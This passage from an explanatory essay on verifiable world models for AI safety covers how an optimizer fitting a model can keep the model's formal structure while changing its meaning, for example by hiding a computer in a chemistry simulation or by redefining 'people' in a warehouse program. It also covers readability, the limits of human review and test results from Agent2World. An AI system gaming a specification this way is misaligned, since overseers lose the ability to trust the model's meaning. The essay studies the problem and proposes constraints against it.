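Drift is one example of how an optimizer can satisfy a model's formal structure without preserving its intended meaning. In an extreme thought experiment, engineers write a quantum chemistry simulator and fix it as the laws of the world. A search program can choose only the starting arrangement of atoms and the rules for turning the simulated state into predicted observations. The engineers hope to find diamonds in the simulation by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement.

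But a simulation of chemistry can contain a computer. The search could find a starting state in which the atoms form a computer, run a different world model on it, and read the predictions off its output. The predictions might improve, since the inner model would not have to simulate every atom. The engineers could still identify every simulated carbon atom, but none of them would correspond to carbon in the real world.

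The warehouse program provides a simpler example. Suppose the recordings show the robot slowing down at a wet patch, and the program has no variable for wet floors. A fitting procedure that can add hidden people could explain the slowdown by placing one there. The program's predictions would all match the recordings, but `people` would now mean "things that slow the robot down".

The danger depends on how hard the optimizer searches and how much freedom it has. A language model that writes code from English rules starts from the usual meanings of words, and a few rounds of repair give it little opportunity to abandon them. A search over millions of programs scored only on predictions does not start from those meanings. Engineers can also remove freedom by building constraints into the model. For example, a convolutional network applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, and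 training cannot change this. In the warehouse, the program could accept a person only if a separate sensor had confirmed one, so fitting could not lead it to add people the sensor had not detected.

### Accuracy, readability and the limits of review

The most accurate model may not be the most readable one. Thane Ruthenis, who is trying to build a method for extracting readable world models, points out in *Research Agenda* that a process that looks for the shortest description of the world might define a new language and write the model in it. Suppose a model takes 1,000,000 bits in human terms and 900,000 in the new language, which itself takes 50,000 bits to define. Switching to the new language would make the full description 50,000 bits shorter, but people could no longer read it.

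Ruthenis nevertheless expects readable models to be possible. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a funding request on Manifund, argues that the human mind already contains an advanced world model that it can interpret in symbols. This answers the claim that every advanced model must be too tangled to read. It is weaker support for an audit, because an auditor has to read a model that another system produced. People also can't fully interpret their own models, and often cannot say how they recognize a face, for example. A commenter on the request objected that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data.

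Even a well-written model can be too long for people to judge well. Critics have told davidad that people judge formal statements badly once they run to a few hundred lines. He replies that good formal concepts may be surprisingly compact, and that each of the several billion lines of Google's code has had at least three reviewers. AI assistants could also help, though he warns that reading their summaries does not replace understanding the formal text.

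Rough arithmetic supports him on size but not on speed. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, three reviewers would each need 5,000 hours to check a model of a million lines, or a little over eight person-years in total. If AI agents then rewrite 1% of the model every day, checking the changes would take 150 hours of reviewing a day, or 19 people working full time. The comparison with Google is also imperfect, because users report many of the bugs that reviewers miss, while a mistake about a rare hazard may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

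Reviewers also have to notice mistakes in the lines they read, even when a program looks finished. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia et al., 2025) used one AI agent to research a domain, another to write a formal model of it, and two more to test that model. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older language model, 93% of the formal models were valid enough to run. But they scored only 64 out of 100 for matching the correct conditions under which actions are possible, and 68 for the effects of those actions.

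Showing reviewers what a program predicts may work better than asking them to read all of its code. One animation of the ten-line program, in which a worker stands still as the robot drives up, would reveal the error in lines 8 and 9 to someone who cannot read Python. The surprising sequences that davidad wants AI to search for and the counterexamples in Ammann's plans would serve the same purpose. Reviewers would still depend on the search to find the right sequence among a vast number of possible ones.

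His other reply is that people can plan with only the parts of a learned model they understand and discard the rest, even if the rest is much larger. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies, because a page can hold the rules of Go but not the best way to play. The model then has to allow for a wider set of possibilities, because the discarded detail leaves uncertainty.

For the warehouse, that set could be any movement up to a certain walking speed, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Line 4 then has to count anyone who could reach the strip before the robot stops. At speed v the robot stops in v/2 seconds. If the maximum walking speed is 1.6 m/s, a worker can cover 0.8v metres in that time, so the limit to each side grows from 0.8 metres to 0.8 + 0.8v metres. When the robot moves at 2 m/s, the limit is 2.4 metres. A worker pressed against the shelves of a three-metre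 aisle is about 1.3 metres from its centre line, so the robot could pass only at about 0.6 m/s or less.
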